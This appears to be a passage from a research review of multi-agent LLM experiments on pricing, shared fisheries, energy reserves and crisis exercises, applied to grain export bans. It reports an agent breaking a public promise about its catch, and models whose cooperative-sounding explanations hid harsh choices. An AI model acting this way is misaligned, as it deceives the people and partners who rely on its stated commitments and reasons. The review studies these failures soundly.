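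The rules of this market make price wars hard to survive. Five firms form ten groups of three. The cheapest firm wins the six groups that include it, the second cheapest wins three of the others, and the third cheapest wins the last one, so the two most expensive firms sell nothing. A firm without sales also loses its savings quickly, because the simulation taxes cash at 5% a day. By the published formula, the starting $500 runs out in about 51 days. A real firm could usually wait longer for its rivals to give up.

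Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms to hold a price above cost whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. When only three had it, more than 80% of firms still failed, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. If customers could compare all five prices, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction. The cheapest firm then wins every sale, so the others can fail without anyone selling below cost.

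Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on a score that combined profit with market-wide measures such as price stability and bankruptcies. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. Survival among untrained firms in the same markets also rose, from 0% to 68%, probably because the trained firms no longer followed price cuts. A government that kept its exports open might reassure others in a similar way, though nobody has tested that.

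The improvement is hard to compare with the earlier failures because the training games lasted only 32 days. With the same starting cash and tax, a firm that traded nothing would still have about $65 at the end, so the slow bankruptcies of the longer game could not occur. Karten and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on its own profit alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from rewarding wider outcomes. The same is unclear for the beer game, where the trained model learned from every position in the chain.

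Buyers pay for this stability, since $2 is 50% above the break-even price. The welfare component of the overall score measures how many firms survive, not what customers pay. A model trained on such a score might keep grain merchants in business during a shortage without holding down the price of bread.

### Restraint when supplies run short

Experiments with shared resources test whether agents take less so that something is left for later. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for the third catch.

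In games where AI agents shared a lake, pasture or river, most models of the time exhausted the resource almost at once. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all 12 months in 53% of games. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer interested only in its own profit joined an established group, the success rate fell to 33%.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) repeated the fishing game with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent now needs 7 fish a round and drops out if it cannot cover a shortfall from its savings. In some games the lake shrinks, and in others the agents can write rules as short programs and vote on them. A game counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and no agent starves.

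| Catch the lake can sustain by the end | Needed by five agents | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Newer models show more restraint when there is enough for everyone. In the lake that never shrinks, fishing continued for all 12 rounds in 72.5% of games without rules, including games in which some agents starved. The average for the 13 models in Piatti and colleagues' main results is about 13%, although that figure also includes the harder pasture and river games. In the worst shortage, fishing lasted all 12 rounds in only 20% of games. The benefit of rules in good conditions is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

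A reserve of 100 fish raised the success rate in the worst shortage from 2.5% to 27.5%. The lake falls 7 fish short of the agents' needs each round, so the reserve could have covered the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents still failed in 29 of 40 games. They overfished as much as they did without the reserve, and they had to pass a rule before anyone could receive fish from it. The reserve therefore helped only the groups that also limited their catch and agreed on how to share.

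Letting the models reason at length also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group had removed at least one member. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Countries cannot vote each other out of the world market, though an exporter can stop selling to a customer.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested agents that could not talk to each other or make rules. Four copies of one model each had to keep a household supplied with electricity, using what the household produced and drawing the rest from a shared reserve. Together they needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when half full.

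When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kWh a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 games. The households could have prevented this by each using 0.46 kWh less, under 5% of their night-time use, to make up the 1.83 kWh difference.

The agents mostly failed to cut back, but there is little sign that they hoarded. In the first half of the game, their requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill, almost exactly matching their needs, which were 1.2 times the maximum refill (11/9.17). Gemini was an exception at 1.48. The second half accounted for over 93% of the electricity that the households had to buy from the grid.

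Self-interest alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, and would drain it at 90%. More patient planning could therefore help even selfish agents. It would help governments less in the earlier payoff table, where restricting exports is the better choice whatever the other side does.

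More reasoning has had mixed effects on restraint. In the energy game, it cut Gemini's average shortfall in the reserve by more than three quarters but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often sustained a slowly growing resource for close to 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically managed about 30. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models were less willing to pay to punish cheats and more often took advantage of others.

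Promises do not guarantee restraint either. In one fishing game from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent publicly promised to catch nothing, then caught five fish once it believed the others had caught none. The total stayed below the limit of nine, so the lake survived. In another game, the same model promised to catch two fish but took none, to avoid a collapse. An importer that relied on such a promise from an exporter could not be sure whether the exporter would do more or less than it had promised.

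### Trade restrictions in crisis exercises

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six LLMs with groups of students in four crisis exercises. Instructors at US universities had written the briefings and lists of possible actions. In an exercise on tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, whoever played the United States had to choose one of five economic measures:

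| Measure | Severity | Chosen in the first round by |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction members of the Chinese Communist Party | Low | Students, ChatGPT |
| Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium | Claude, Mistral, Qwen |
| Cut semiconductor exports to China by 10% | Medium | Gemini |
| Cut them by 50% | Medium to high | Grok |
| Stop them completely | High | Nobody |

Every option restricted trade in some way, so the choices show how severe a measure each model preferred, but not whether it would have restricted trade at all. Two of the six models chose to limit exports and the students did not, but this comparison rests on a single decision by one group of students. A separate list of diplomatic actions included easing or lifting restrictions on Chinese goods, but the students, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen each chose a call, a visit or a summit.

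Across all four exercises, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Severity rose between the rounds for the students and for every model. The students learned the first-round results before playing the second round, while each model chose both rounds for every country in a single answer. Each model therefore had no real opponent, so its rise in severity is not evidence of retaliation. The second list of options may also have been harsher.

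The models' explanations sounded cooperative, and about a third rested mainly on stability and de-escalation. Grok gave this kind of reason most often and also chose the deepest export cut. The category includes deterrence, so it can justify a harsh measure as easily as a mild one. A ministry that relied on an agent's stated reasons could badly misjudge what the agent would do.

How a choice is presented can matter more than the argument for it. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, replayed 121 proposals that agents had accepted in a simulation of AI policy. Without the proposal, agents took the action in 5.8% of cases. A partner's full pitch raised this to 35.5%, and just listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5%. Rehm found a similar sensitivity in votes on a rule to expel a member, which passed 8% of the time when the ballot named who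 would be expelled immediately and 55% when the expulsion would come later. If trade decisions work the same way, an agent would choose an export ban far more often when the ban is on its list of options than when it has to think of one itself.

### The missing experiment on export bans

No published experiment appears to have let AI agents choose export bans on a real trade network. The network models of food trade use real data, but no AI agent makes the decisions in them. In *Shachi* (2025), LLM traders became more likely to sell after reading news of the US tariffs of April 2025, so they reacted to a trade measure without being able to impose one. Each of the other experiments covers part of the decision:

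| Experiment | What it can answer | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| TradeWar | How a deal between two countries affects others' access, and how far scores fall after a shock | A commodity price, and a record of what agents did unilaterally |
| Agent Bazaar | Whether agents' pricing decisions can destabilise a market, and whether training can prevent it | A shortage |
| Shared fishery and energy reserve | Whether agents take less when supply cannot meet everyone's needs | Prices, and owners who can withhold their own supply |
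| Crisis exercises | How severe a restriction a model picks from a list | Separate agents that react to each other |

The shared-resource games most closely resemble the behaviour of importers, who draw on a common supply. An exporter is in a different position because it already owns the grain. An agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for itself next month, whereas most of the harm from an export ban falls on other countries. Agents could therefore learn to protect a shared lake and still have no reason to keep exporting.
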